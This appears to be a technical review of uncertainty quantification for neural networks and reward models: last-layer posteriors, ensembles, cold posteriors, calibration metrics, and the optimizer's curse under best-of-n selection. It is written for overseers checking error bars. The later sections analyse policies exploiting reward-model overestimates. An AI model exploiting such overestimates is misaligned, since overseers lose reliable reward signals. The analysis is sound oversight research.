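*Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks* (Franssen and Szabó, 2022) proves that one method has honest coverage. The method trains a network on half of the data, discards its last layer, and treats the outputs of the remaining layers as fixed features. It then puts a prior on the weights that combine these features and uses the other half of the data to compute the posterior for those weights.

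The theorem covers regression with independent normal noise of known variance and inputs spread uniformly over a d-dimensional cube. The true function must have a known smoothness β and a known bound on its size. The network must be sparse, with most of its weights equal to zero, and have a prescribed depth and width, bounded outputs and nearly orthogonal features. Training must come close to the best possible fit, the prior density must be positive and continuous, and the credible ball must be centred close to the best combination of the features.

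Under these assumptions, for any small δ, there is a constant L for which

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{f_0} P_{f_0}\big(f_0 \in C(L \log(n)^3)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

C(L log(n)³) is the credible ball with its radius multiplied by L log(n)³, and the infimum is over all bounded true functions in the smoothness class. The theorem gives no value for L. For a function of one input with β = 1, the original radius is of order n^(−1/3). At n = 10,000, this is 0.046 and log(n)³ is about 780 (using the natural logarithm), so the inflated radius is about 36 if L and the other constants are 1. That is too large to be useful for a function whose values are around 1. With the same constants, the inflated radius would fall below 1 only after about 25 trillion observations.

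The logarithmic factor comes from the features. Franssen and Szabó's proof splits the error into the error in the weights on the features, which the posterior measures, and the distance from the true function to the nearest combination of the features. The best available bound on this distance includes log(n)³. The posterior holds the features fixed, so its radius doesn't include this distance.

Their simulations still need some inflation, but much less. They used two test functions of one input, both with β = 1, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Each table cell gives the result for the first function, then the second.

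| Observations | Average error ÷ credible radius | Coverage, radius unchanged | Coverage, radius × √log n | Coverage, radius × log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1, 2.4 | 0%, 0% | 89%, 83% | 95%, 93% |
| 5,000 | 2.3, 2.8 | 0%, 0% | 90%, 69% | 99.7%, 98.6% |
| 10,000 | 2.5, 2.9 | 0%, 0% | 85%, 74% | 100%, 100% |
| 50,000 | 2.5, 3.8 | 0%, 0% | 93%, 0.3% | 100%, 100% |

The original credible balls had essentially no coverage at any sample size. Multiplying their radius by log n (9.2 at n = 10,000) gave almost full coverage in the larger samples, but multiplying it by √log n did not. For the second function, the ratio of error to radius rose from 2.4 to 3.8 as the sample size increased, so an inflation factor chosen on a small dataset would have been too small for a larger one.

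In these simulations, Franssen and Szabó trained ordinary dense networks by gradient descent without enforcing sparsity or near-orthogonality, so the results apply to more realistic networks than the theorem does. However, both the simulations and the theorem use the true smoothness to set the network's size, and nobody knows that value for a reward function.

They also give an example of how a last-layer posterior can fail. If a network's output is never negative, inserting an extra layer with a single unit just before the output leaves the network's function unchanged, but the posterior then covers only one weight and becomes far too confident. The orthogonality condition alone does not rule this out, since a single feature has nothing to overlap with, but the theorem also prescribes the number of features, which is about 22 when β = 1 and n = 10,000. An overseer who receives error bars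 from a last layer should ask how many distinct features that layer has and whether anyone has measured the error in the features themselves.

### Why ensemble members agree on a wrong answer

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, separate the sources of error that an ensemble's spread includes from those it omits. In regression, let f be the true function and f̂ the trained network's prediction, which depends on the dataset D and the random seed γ. If f̄ is the average of f̂ over both, the expected squared error is

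$$E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big] = (\bar f-f)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(E_\gamma[\hat f]\big) + E_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat f)\big].$$

The terms on the right are the squared bias, the variance from the data and the variance from training randomness. A deep ensemble uses one dataset and varies only the seed, so its spread estimates only the last term.

Members share a bias because they have the same design, the same mislabelled examples and the same penalties against complicated functions. They therefore tend to smooth over the same details. Starting from different random weights does not correct this bias in f̄, and neither does adding members, which only gives a more precise estimate of the spread around f̄.

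Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with a function of one input that is smooth on the right, where there is a lot of noise, and oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost none. The left side has more than seven cycles in less than half of the input range. The ensemble missed much of this detail, but its members made similar predictions, so its estimate of epistemic uncertainty there was low.

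The missing error appeared in the noise estimate instead. Each member also predicted the noise variance, and a network trained this way learns to predict roughly the true noise variance plus the squared error of its own prediction. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the network will predict a noise variance of about 0.26. A trainer who penalises only disagreement between members would ignore this number, although most of it is error that a better model could remove.

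Jiménez and colleagues then trained networks on 20 fresh datasets with 10 seeds each, to measure the data and training variances together. The ten-member ensemble's spread was smaller than this combined variance, as were the estimates from the other methods they tried, including ensembles trained on resampled data. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately.

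*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about the variance. Jain and Bates measured mutual information, or how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about a label. For each task, they trained an ordinary ensemble on the full dataset and another ensemble on each of many randomly reweighted copies of it. The part of the mutual information due to data variation was 11% as large as the part due to training randomness on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It was 30% as large on the larger image set ImageNet, 37% on news articles and 66% on 900 images of skin lesions. The ordinary ensemble captured 84% to 98% of the part due to training randomness.

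For small spreads, these ratios are roughly ratios of variances, so they can be used to estimate coverage. If the training variance is 1 and the data variance is 0.66, the worst case above, the average of ten members has an error variance of 0.66 + 0.1 = 0.76, since averaging removes most of the training randomness. With normal errors and no bias, an interval of ±1.96 member standard deviations covers the truth about 95% of the time. With a bias of three member standard deviations, coverage falls to about 13%. With the same bias, a hundred members would lower it to about 10%.

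On these figures, shared bias is a greater danger than the missing data variance. But Jain and Bates assume that the model is correctly specified, so their analysis leaves out the bias. Reweighting one dataset may also understate how much fresh data would change the network. Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. This could be good advice for reducing variance, but an overseer worried about shared errors would benefit more from data that reveal them.

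Ensembles can achieve correct coverage when they are designed to account for variation in the data. *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (2025) trains members on separate parts of a dataset or on resampled versions of it, then combines the members to estimate how much more likely an observation is under one distribution than another. In a test with normal distributions, small ensembles gave intervals that were too narrow, but coverage was about right with 16 members. The networks could fit the true function well in this test, so there was little shared bias, which adding members would not remove.

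### Measured coverage

Sommer and colleagues compared deep ensembles with two samplers on six public regression datasets. The samplers were their Langevin method and the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a slower version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and they started both from trained networks. All the networks had two hidden layers of 16 units, and each result is an average over three data splits. The calibration error in the table is the root-mean-square gap between stated and observed coverage at the 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% levels, so an error of 0.10 means a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

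| Dataset | Test cases per split, about | Deep ensemble | NUTS | Langevin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 300 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Bike hire | 3,480 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Concrete strength | 210 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| Building energy | 150 | 0.215 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| Protein structure | 9,150 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Yacht resistance | 60 | 0.253 | 0.188 | 0.133 |

The Langevin method was clearly better on three datasets and about equal to the ensemble on the rest. The ensemble's intervals were too wide for bike hire and too narrow for protein structure, so no single correction would have fixed both. The samplers' intervals tended to be slightly too wide. The yacht test sets had about 60 cases each, so chance alone could move the observed coverage of a correct 95% interval by about 3 points in a typical split.

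These figures measure coverage of new outcomes, which include noise. An interval for the underlying function could have much lower coverage, as in the one-mean example. The comparison is therefore good evidence that sampling can improve predictive intervals in small networks, but weaker evidence about epistemic error bars.

Simulated car crashes come closer to testing an epistemic interval, because the simulator's output contains no random noise. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained ten networks to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms when it hits a barrier. The designs differed only in the thickness of two steel parts. The reported interval was the ensemble's average plus or minus two standard deviations, which should cover about 95% of true values if the errors are normal.

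Coverage averaged 42.2% across five test runs, with individual results of 5%, 67%, 6%, 67% and 65%. In the two worst runs, nine of the ten networks made almost identical predictions and shared the same error. The tenth had trained badly, with an error of 6.7% against about 2.5% for the others, and Chavare attributes the wider intervals in the other three runs to its disagreement with the rest. Removing it would probably have made the predictions more accurate but the coverage worse. The three runs with wider intervals also have a listed steel thickness above the study's stated design range, which may have contributed to the widening.

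A single network with concrete dropout had 100% coverage in all five runs. Its intervals averaged 13.75 mm wide, against 7.65 mm for the ensemble, and its average prediction error was 4.5%, against 2.9%. This doesn't establish that dropout is reliable. The single-author study covers one type of beam, with 85 training simulations and five test runs, and measures coverage at only one point on the beam. Each run has 101 time steps, but errors at neighbouring steps are closely related, so the 505 steps amount to far fewer independent tests. If a new run had only a 55% chance of staying entirely inside the dropout interval, all five would still do so about 5% of the time.

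The ensemble result is more informative despite the small sample, because Chavare could see the shared error directly. It shows that an ensemble can be accurate, and its members can agree closely, while its coverage is very poor, but it gives no reason to expect 42% coverage elsewhere.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods, including Bayesian and ensemble methods, on seven datasets. The hardest tests used conditions missing from the training data, such as concrete older than any tested specimen or an engine with a new type of fault. The 11 methods that always gave an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%, against a target of 95%. Settings that gave better results on the original kind of data were not reliably better in these tests (rank correlation 0.04).

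The ensembles ranked their errors correctly, giving wider intervals to cases with larger errors, but the intervals were too narrow overall. This ranking can help decide which cases a person should see first, but a lower confidence bound also requires intervals of the right width.

None of these studies' tests on text measured coverage. Jain and Bates used TinyBERT, a language model with 14.5 million weights, to classify news, but they measured mutual information. Sommer and colleagues also sampled small text models trained on film reviews, and reported the models' accuracy and the probability the models gave to the correct labels.

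### Cold posteriors

A better approximation to the posterior does not always predict better. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues found that Bayesian neural networks often predicted better after a deliberate change to the posterior:

$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}, \qquad T<1.$$

A cold posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, with T below 1, unlike the tempering used for misspecified models, which raises only the likelihood to a power. If the posterior is normal, cooling leaves its centre unchanged and multiplies every variance by T. At T = 0.1, an interval that had 95% coverage would have only 46%.

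The finding seemed to show that something was wrong with the prior or likelihood. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior much more accurately with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and traced most of the effect in their experiments to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Later work found that the effect could persist even with a principled treatment of augmentation. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a wrong model produces the effect only when the ordinary posterior underfits, that is, fits even the training data too loosely.

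Experiments published by Cheng and colleagues in November 2026 suggest that the approximation is another major cause of the cold posterior effect. They tried several approximation methods with four kinds of prior on three image datasets, without data augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Changing the kind of prior made little difference. Mean-field methods showed a strong cold posterior effect, while the Laplace approximation gave mixed results. They also cite recent work by Odgers and others, which found that mean-field methods can overestimate the variance of predictions and that lowering the temperature can compensate.

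The two-weight example shows why this repair is risky. Cooling the mean-field approximation to T = 0.53 gives the right variance for the familiar input, but it lowers coverage from 46% to 35% for the unusual input, where the interval was already too narrow. Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature on validation data. This is sensible for improving predictions on similar cases, but it could mislead an overseer concerned mainly with unusual outputs.

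Cooling can also improve decisions without improving uncertainty estimates. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that lower temperatures improved the scores of Bayesian Q-learning, which learns the value of actions, in a set of small video games. It notes that cooling deliberately understates uncertainty. *A Generalized Tangent Approximation based Variational Inference Framework for Strongly Super-Gaussian Likelihoods* (2025) tested a regression without neural networks on 100 simulated datasets and found that more concentrated approximate posteriors gave better estimates but lower coverage.

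### Testing the stand-in

An overseer can compare a variational or Laplace approximation with long sampling runs on a network small enough to sample well. The comparison should use predictions instead of weights, and should separate familiar inputs from unusual ones. Error bars that are too wide on familiar inputs and too narrow on unusual ones suggest that the approximation is missing correlations between weights. For dropout, the overseer can retrain on growing subsets of the data. If accuracy improves while the spread of predictions barely changes, the dropout rate is probably determining that spread.

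For an ensemble, the overseer can again simulate datasets from a known true function, train a full ensemble on each, and compare the error of the average prediction with the spread of the members' predictions. If the members share a bias, they will all be wrong in the same direction, by several times their spread, on the same inputs in most datasets. The overseer can also drop one member at a time to check whether the coverage depends on a single badly trained network.

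Jiménez and colleagues' version of this test took 200 networks, which is practical only when the networks are small. When they can't generate new data, they split the real dataset into separate parts, but each network then trains on less data than the deployed one. The simulated true function should not come from a network of the same design, because the ensemble members would probably learn it easily and share little bias.

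## Judging reward model uncertainty on held-out comparisons

Reward models can have problems with the prior, the likelihood and the approximation at once, and people rarely check for each separately. They usually test the finished model on held-out comparisons. This can show that the predicted preferences are right on average, but it is much weaker evidence about the interval for any particular reward.

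### How the error bars are built

A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, called the backbone, which turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small final layer, the head, turns the embedding into a reward. The table lists four common ways to add an error bar to that reward, with the settings used in *RewardUQ*.

| Method | Source of the spread | What stays fixed |
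|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 20 small networks with different random starts | The backbone |
| Low-rank adapters | 8 sets of small trainable additions to the backbone, each with its own head | The backbone's original weights |
| Dropout | 20 random maskings of the embedding | All the trained weights |
| Bayesian linear head | A formula for the posterior over the head's weights | The backbone |

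An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix, and only the thin matrices are trained. At rank 16, the setting used here, the adapter for a matrix with 16.8 million weights has about 131,000 trainable numbers. The dropout method trains the policy on the comparisons, without a separate head. An answer's reward depends on how much more likely the answer is under the trained policy than under the original model.

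Heads trained on the same embeddings and comparisons tend to converge on the same solution, so the framework adds a penalty that pulls each head towards its own random starting weights. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which also trains an ensemble of heads, explains that the heads must differ for the ensemble to estimate uncertainty. But the length of the error bar then depends partly on the penalty strength the trainer picks.

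Small ensembles also give poor estimates of the variance in their members' scores. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members. If the scores are normally distributed, about 9% of answers will get an error bar less than half as long as the one from a very large ensemble of the same kind. With 20 members, this happens to fewer than one answer in 1,000.

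### What the Bayesian linear head leaves out

The Bayesian linear head needs only one model. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding z, and a normal prior with precision λ applies to the weights θ. A Laplace approximation then gives

$$r = \theta^\top z, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top + \lambda I,$$

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers. Each comparison adds precision in the direction in which its two embeddings differ. The error bar u is therefore long when z points in a direction that few comparisons covered.

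This formula treats the embeddings as exact, as does the last-layer posterior that Franssen and Szabó studied, so u leaves out any error in the features the backbone has learned. Some of the backbones in *RewardUQ* had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons, and u also leaves out any errors they learned from those.

Suppose two medical answers differ by one digit in a dose, and the backbone gives them embeddings that differ by 0.1 in a single direction. If 10,000 training comparisons each differed by 1 in that direction, H in that direction is about 10,000, and the standard deviation of the reward difference is 0.1/√10,000, or 0.001. With a weight of 1 in that direction, the head's estimate of the reward difference is 0.1 ± 0.002 (two standard deviations), even if one of the doses is lethal.

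The formula also simplifies the Laplace approximation by dropping a factor of p(1 − p) from each comparison's term, where p is the predicted preference probability. The framework does this to save computation, as earlier work did. Because the factor is never more than 1/4, dropping it makes u at most half as large as it should be where the data outweigh the prior. The framework then sets the multiplier β to 0.5 for this method, compared with 2 for separate heads and dropout. The resulting interval extends at most a quarter of a standard deviation to each side, so it would contain the true reward only about 20% of the time even if the Laplace approximation were otherwise exact.

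In directions that the comparisons rarely cover, the error can go the other way. As written, the framework averages the loss over comparisons when it fits θ but sums their contributions in H. With N comparisons, the prior used in the fit is therefore N times stronger than the prior used for the error bar.

As an alternative to last-layer methods, Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, maintain a posterior over a few directions in the space of all the network's weights. In simulated control tasks, its calibration matched or exceeded that of four common alternatives. The uncertainty estimate still excludes weight changes outside those directions.

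### Disagreement that means nothing

Comparisons determine rewards only up to an arbitrary constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that an ensemble's median or minimum is meaningless if its members have different constants. The standard deviation has the same problem. The table shows two possible two-member ensembles scoring answers A and B to the same prompt.

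| | Member 1: A, B | Member 2: A, B | Spread of each answer's score | Spread of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same preference | 3, 2 | 1, 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Opposite preferences | 3, 0 | 1, 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

In the top row, both members prefer A by 1 and disagree only about the constant. In the bottom row, they disagree about which answer is better. Both rows have average scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, and the same spreads of single scores, so we cannot distinguish the two ensembles using r and u.

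Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by penalising the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair. If this brings the sums to zero, both members in the top row score A at 0.5 and B at −0.5, so the spread falls to zero. In the bottom row, each answer's spread stays at 1.41, and the two add up to 2.83, the correct spread for the difference.

This centring does not guarantee that the variance reflects genuine uncertainty, although *ActiveUltraFeedback* says it does. The penalty applies only to training pairs, so the members' rewards can still differ by a constant on a new prompt. It also makes a pair's rewards average zero whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible, so a single reward does not show whether an answer is good. *RewardUQ*'s tuning switched centring off for the separate heads on three of ten backbones, even though the paper calls centring crucial.

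Arbitrary constants can also hide real disagreement. Suppose the members agree about one answer and disagree about another with a standard deviation of 1. If their constants vary independently of this disagreement, with a standard deviation of 3, the error bars become 3 and 3.16. A trainer who subtracts one error bar from each reward then penalises the contested answer by only 0.16 more than the other, when the difference should be 1.

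The linear head has a version of this problem. If every embedding contains the same component of size 1, that component cancels in every comparison, so H stays at λ in that direction. With λ = 0.01, every answer has an error bar of at least 10, however much data the trainer collects.

One can check whether reward models disagree only by meaningless constant offsets by comparing the spread of single rewards with the spread of reward differences. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, did this with ten linear heads on one frozen backbone. The median variance of a single answer's reward was above 3, and the differences also varied substantially. They conclude that the disagreement is meaningful. Their result rules out offsets as the whole explanation, but the heads were trained for only half a pass through the same data. With fixed embeddings and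 weight decay, they should eventually reach the same weights, so much of the spread may only reflect how early training stopped. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes a similar ensemble of 20 heads, trained until its accuracy stopped improving. That is a sensible stopping rule, but it gives no reason to think the remaining spread is the right size.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, avoid the constant by training a model that takes both answers and predicts the difference in their rewards. This seems better whenever a decision only requires ranking answers to the same prompt.

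### What RewardUQ measured

*RewardUQ* is the most systematic comparison of these methods on held-out data. It tuned each method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. It also trained models on the Skywork (about 77,000 comparisons) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000) datasets. The final test was RewardBench, a public benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. The backbones were general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and Skywork models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights that had already been trained to predict rewards. Adapters and dropout needed more computation, so *RewardUQ* tested them only on models with up to 4 billion weights.

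It reports two calibration errors. Both sort the comparisons into bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\big|, \qquad \text{EBCE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\max\big(\bar l_m - \bar y_m,\ 0\big).$$

Here n is the number of comparisons, n_m is the number in bin m, and ȳ_m is the share of comparisons in bin m that the first answer won. The expected calibration error (ECE) bins comparisons by their predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin, p̄_m, with the observed share. The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) bins them by their lower bound instead, and counts an error only when the average lower bound, l̄_m, is above the observed share. Each comparison is entered in both orders. Reversing the answers turns an upper bound into a lower one, so the same formula checks both ends of the interval.

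The tuning rejected settings with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01, and chose among the rest by a ranking score. The score treats a prediction as confident if the two answers' reward intervals do not overlap. If T and F are the shares of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the shares that are also confident, the score is

$$\frac{CT}{T+0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F+0.2T}.$$

The Bayesian linear head scored best in most settings, but separate heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. Both methods did much better on backbones already trained to predict rewards. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, every method had an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01. Across all settings, ECE was typically below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04, though the EBCE of separate heads rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter backbone.

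The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models being more overconfident. Most of the small models' predictions were close to 50%, but their more certain predictions were also slightly overconfident.

### How half the intervals can miss

Even an EBCE of 0.04 can mean that many intervals miss the true probability. Each comparison enters the calculation in both orders, and its lower bound can be too high in only one of them. Ignoring sampling noise, an EBCE of 0.04 therefore means that intervals miss by at least 0.08 on average, counting those that contain the true probability as zero. If no interval misses by more than 0.20, at least 40% of them must miss. Under the same limit, at least 10% must miss at the tuning threshold of 0.01.

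An EBCE of zero doesn't show that the intervals are right either. Suppose a reward model scores one answer 0.85 higher than the other in every comparison, with an error bar of 0.25 on each reward. It therefore gives the higher-scored answer a 70% chance of winning, with an interval from 59% to 79%. The true probabilities are as follows.

| Share of comparisons | True probability | Does the interval contain it? |
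|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | Yes |
| 25% | 50% | No |
| 25% | 90% | No |

The favoured answer wins 70% of comparisons overall, as predicted, so the ECE is zero. The lower bounds average 59% for the favoured answer and 21% for the other, below the observed win rates of 70% and 30%. The EBCE is therefore also zero, even though half the intervals miss the true value. In a quarter of comparisons the two answers are equally good, but the model is confident that one is better.

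The ranking score makes this problem worse. This model scores 0.24 because all its predictions are confident and 70% are correct. If the trainer widened the intervals until they all contained the true probabilities, the intervals for the two rewards would overlap in every comparison and the score would fall to zero. A model with no error bars would still score 0.24. Its intervals would have zero width, which makes the EBCE half the ECE, so it would pass both tuning thresholds if its ECE were at most 0.02.

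Bounds of 0% and 100% always have an EBCE of zero. Two ensemble members whose rewards differ by a large constant can produce nearly these bounds even when they agree about every preference. So although a high EBCE proves that intervals fail to cover their targets, a low EBCE can occur with intervals of almost any width.

Computing errors separately for each kind of prompt can reveal some that cancel when all prompts are pooled. *RewardUQ* does this for RewardBench's four main categories before averaging. But if each pair has only one label, nobody can tell whether a particular answer had a 50% or a 90% chance of winning. Even the exact probability would determine only the difference between the two answers' rewards, and if raters disagree, that might not be the difference the overseer wants.

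### Does the spread follow the error?

Researchers can avoid the problem of single labels by setting the true probabilities themselves. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained one model on all their human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They drew new labels from it, trained ensembles on some of the data, and compared each ensemble's variance with its actual error. Every ensemble member started from the same pretrained model with its own random final layer, and training adjusted the whole network. In most ensembles, each member also trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

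On human labels, the ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, but the variance between its members' predictions only weakly tracked the error. The rank correlation between variance and error, which would be 1 if both put the cases in the same order, rose from 0.25 with three members to a maximum of 0.36 with 42. Using the variance to choose which 4,096 comparisons to label worked about as well as choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

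That explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence against the error bars than it looks. Suppose an ensemble's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in half the cases and 2 in the rest, and its error bars match those standard deviations exactly. The rank correlation between error bar and error size would be about 0.35, because even a case with a long error bar often has a small error by chance. If the standard deviations were 1 and 10, the correlation would be 0.76. A correlation of 0.36 could therefore come from bad error bars or from good ones that vary little between cases.

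The correlation would also stay the same if every error bar were ten times shorter, but coverage would fall sharply. Gleave and Irving reported only the correlation. Since the true probabilities were known, they could have measured coverage in the same experiment by counting how often the intervals contained those probabilities.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues suggest that summarisation may be too narrow a task for a fair test. They trained three linear heads on a shared backbone, using more varied instructions, and took the lowest of the three rewards as their estimate. They call this estimate "technically miscalibrated", but found that it did better than predicted when it was very certain. Erring in that direction is useful for a cautious estimate, but their test also used preference predictions and did not check whether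 the lowest reward was below the true one.

### Prompts unlike the training data

Held-out comparisons usually resemble the training data, but an overseer most needs error bars on data that doesn't. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained models five times each, producing 25 reward models. On familiar data, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 25 was only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. On unfamiliar outputs, their rewards diverged, and reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model were more likely to make the same mistakes. Separate heads on one backbone have even more in common, so their agreement on an unfamiliar prompt is weak evidence that they are right.

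Xu and colleagues tested their pairwise model on two benchmarks that differed from its training data. The model's uncertainty measures how far a pair is from the training pairs and is calculated similarly to the linear head's. Average uncertainty was higher on both benchmarks than on the original dataset, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. The p-values were below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶, so chance is an implausible explanation, but they don't measure whether the uncertainty was large enough.

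Their model divides the predicted reward difference by the uncertainty, which is never below 1. This moves uncertain predictions towards 50% but cannot reverse a wrong ranking. They cite a leading reward model with 46.6% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, on the hard part of one benchmark, where a better style can disguise a worse answer. Lower confidence would help in such cases, but the model would have to detect that they are unusual, and its training data may well have included similarly attractive styles.

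Some rewards have a measurable true value. A process reward model, for example, scores each step of a solution by the chance that it will lead to a correct answer, and testers can estimate that chance by having the language model finish the solution many times. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compared such scores with the true success probabilities and found them consistently too high. The overestimates were largest for weaker language models, because the scores did not depend on which model was solving the problem. Recalibration brought the average error close to zero, but the standard recalibration methods did poorly on unfamiliar competition problems. Individual intervals can still miss in both directions when the average error is zero, as in the table above, but here testers could count the misses by comparing each interval with the estimated success probability.

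For ordinary preferences, the nearest equivalent is to ask many people about the same pair. With 100 independent judgements, the observed win rate has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. In the example where half the intervals miss, about 96% or more of the pairs with intervals that miss would have observed win rates outside those intervals, compared with about 3% of the other pairs. Testing 200 pairs this way would take 20,000 judgements, about a third of the number of training comparisons in UltraFeedback.

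The sample should include unfamiliar prompts and small but important edits, such as a changed dose. If the misses are mostly on one kind of prompt, errors elsewhere were probably cancelling them in the averages. If the intervals are very wide but the members agree about the differences, the arbitrary constant is the likely cause. If the model's uncertainty is close to zero for an edit that most judges consider serious, the backbone probably doesn't represent the edit, and adding more heads to the same backbone will not help.

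## Judging reward uncertainty after a policy has been optimised against it

Held-out comparisons test a reward model on answers that were not selected for their scores. Training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, which can score highly because they are good or because the reward model greatly overestimates them. Large errors are therefore more common among the optimised policy's answers than among typical ones, and uncertainty intervals that contain the true reward for typical answers can miss it for most optimised answers.

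### A hundred equally good answers

Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores each one with an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The trainer subtracts 1.96 from each score to get a lower bound. For any single answer, this bound is below the true reward 97.5% of the time. The trainer then keeps the answer with the highest bound, a procedure called best-of-n sampling.

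Since the standard errors are equal, the winner is the answer with the luckiest error. Its bound is false if any of the 100 errors exceeds 1.96, which has probability

$$1-0.975^{100}\approx 0.92.$$

For all 100 bounds to hold at once 97.5% of the time, the trainer has to subtract 3.48 standard errors instead of 1.96.

| Candidates | Chance that the highest bound is false | Average error in the winning score | Standard errors needed for all bounds to hold |
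|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 22% | 1.54 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 92% | 2.51 | 3.48 |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 3.24 | 4.05 |
| 12,500 | practically 100% | 3.9 | 4.61 |

If the errors are normally distributed, a simultaneous bound widens only slowly as candidates are added, as the last column shows. The figure of 4.61 requires the errors to be normal out to events with a probability of two in a million, and nobody has checked reward models that far out. A policy trained by reinforcement learning also has no fixed number of candidates to count.

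Subtracting 3.48 instead of 1.96 makes the winner's reported value trustworthy but doesn't change which answer wins, because every score falls by the same amount. *Valuing Winners* (2026) studies the same problem in randomised experiments and shows that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to avoid overestimating the winner or to avoid choosing badly.

Equal true values are an unfavourable case. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the average disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because the choice then depends more on the true values and less on the errors. Correlated errors also lower the chance that the highest bound is false, from 92% to about 40% if any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. The shared part of the error raises or lowers all the scores together, so it can't affect the choice, though it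 can make every bound false at once.

### The Bayesian reply

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth zero and whose estimates have a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by that amount. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, points out that the mistake is believing the winning estimate, not choosing that option.

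Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Let m_i be the posterior mean of option i's true value θ_i, and let I be the option that someone picks after seeing the data D. Then

$$E[\theta_I \mid D] = m_I,$$

because I is a fixed number once D is known. The same holds for credible intervals. A posterior is "already fully conditioned on the data", in the words of Philip Dawid that Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, quotes, so it makes no difference whether someone chose the quantity in advance or because it looked good.

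This is correct for searches of any size, but it assumes that the prior and likelihood are right, and its guarantee holds only on average over true values drawn from the prior. In the next table, the 100 candidates' true values are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, and a 97.5% lower bound is computed from the posterior. A flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, gives the ordinary bound, the score minus 1.96.

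| Standard deviation of true values | Prior | Typical bound is false | Winner's bound is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | Flat | 2.5% | 40% |
| 0.5 | Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.7% | 12% |
| 0 | Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.3% | 24% |
| 0 | Flat | 2.5% | 92% |

The winner's bound holds as often as stated only when the prior is correct. The third row is the most worrying for an overseer. Its prior is only twice as wide as it should be, and its bounds look too cautious on typical answers, but the winner's bound is false almost five times as often as stated. An overseer who tested the bounds on typical answers would have seen a reason to shorten the error bars.

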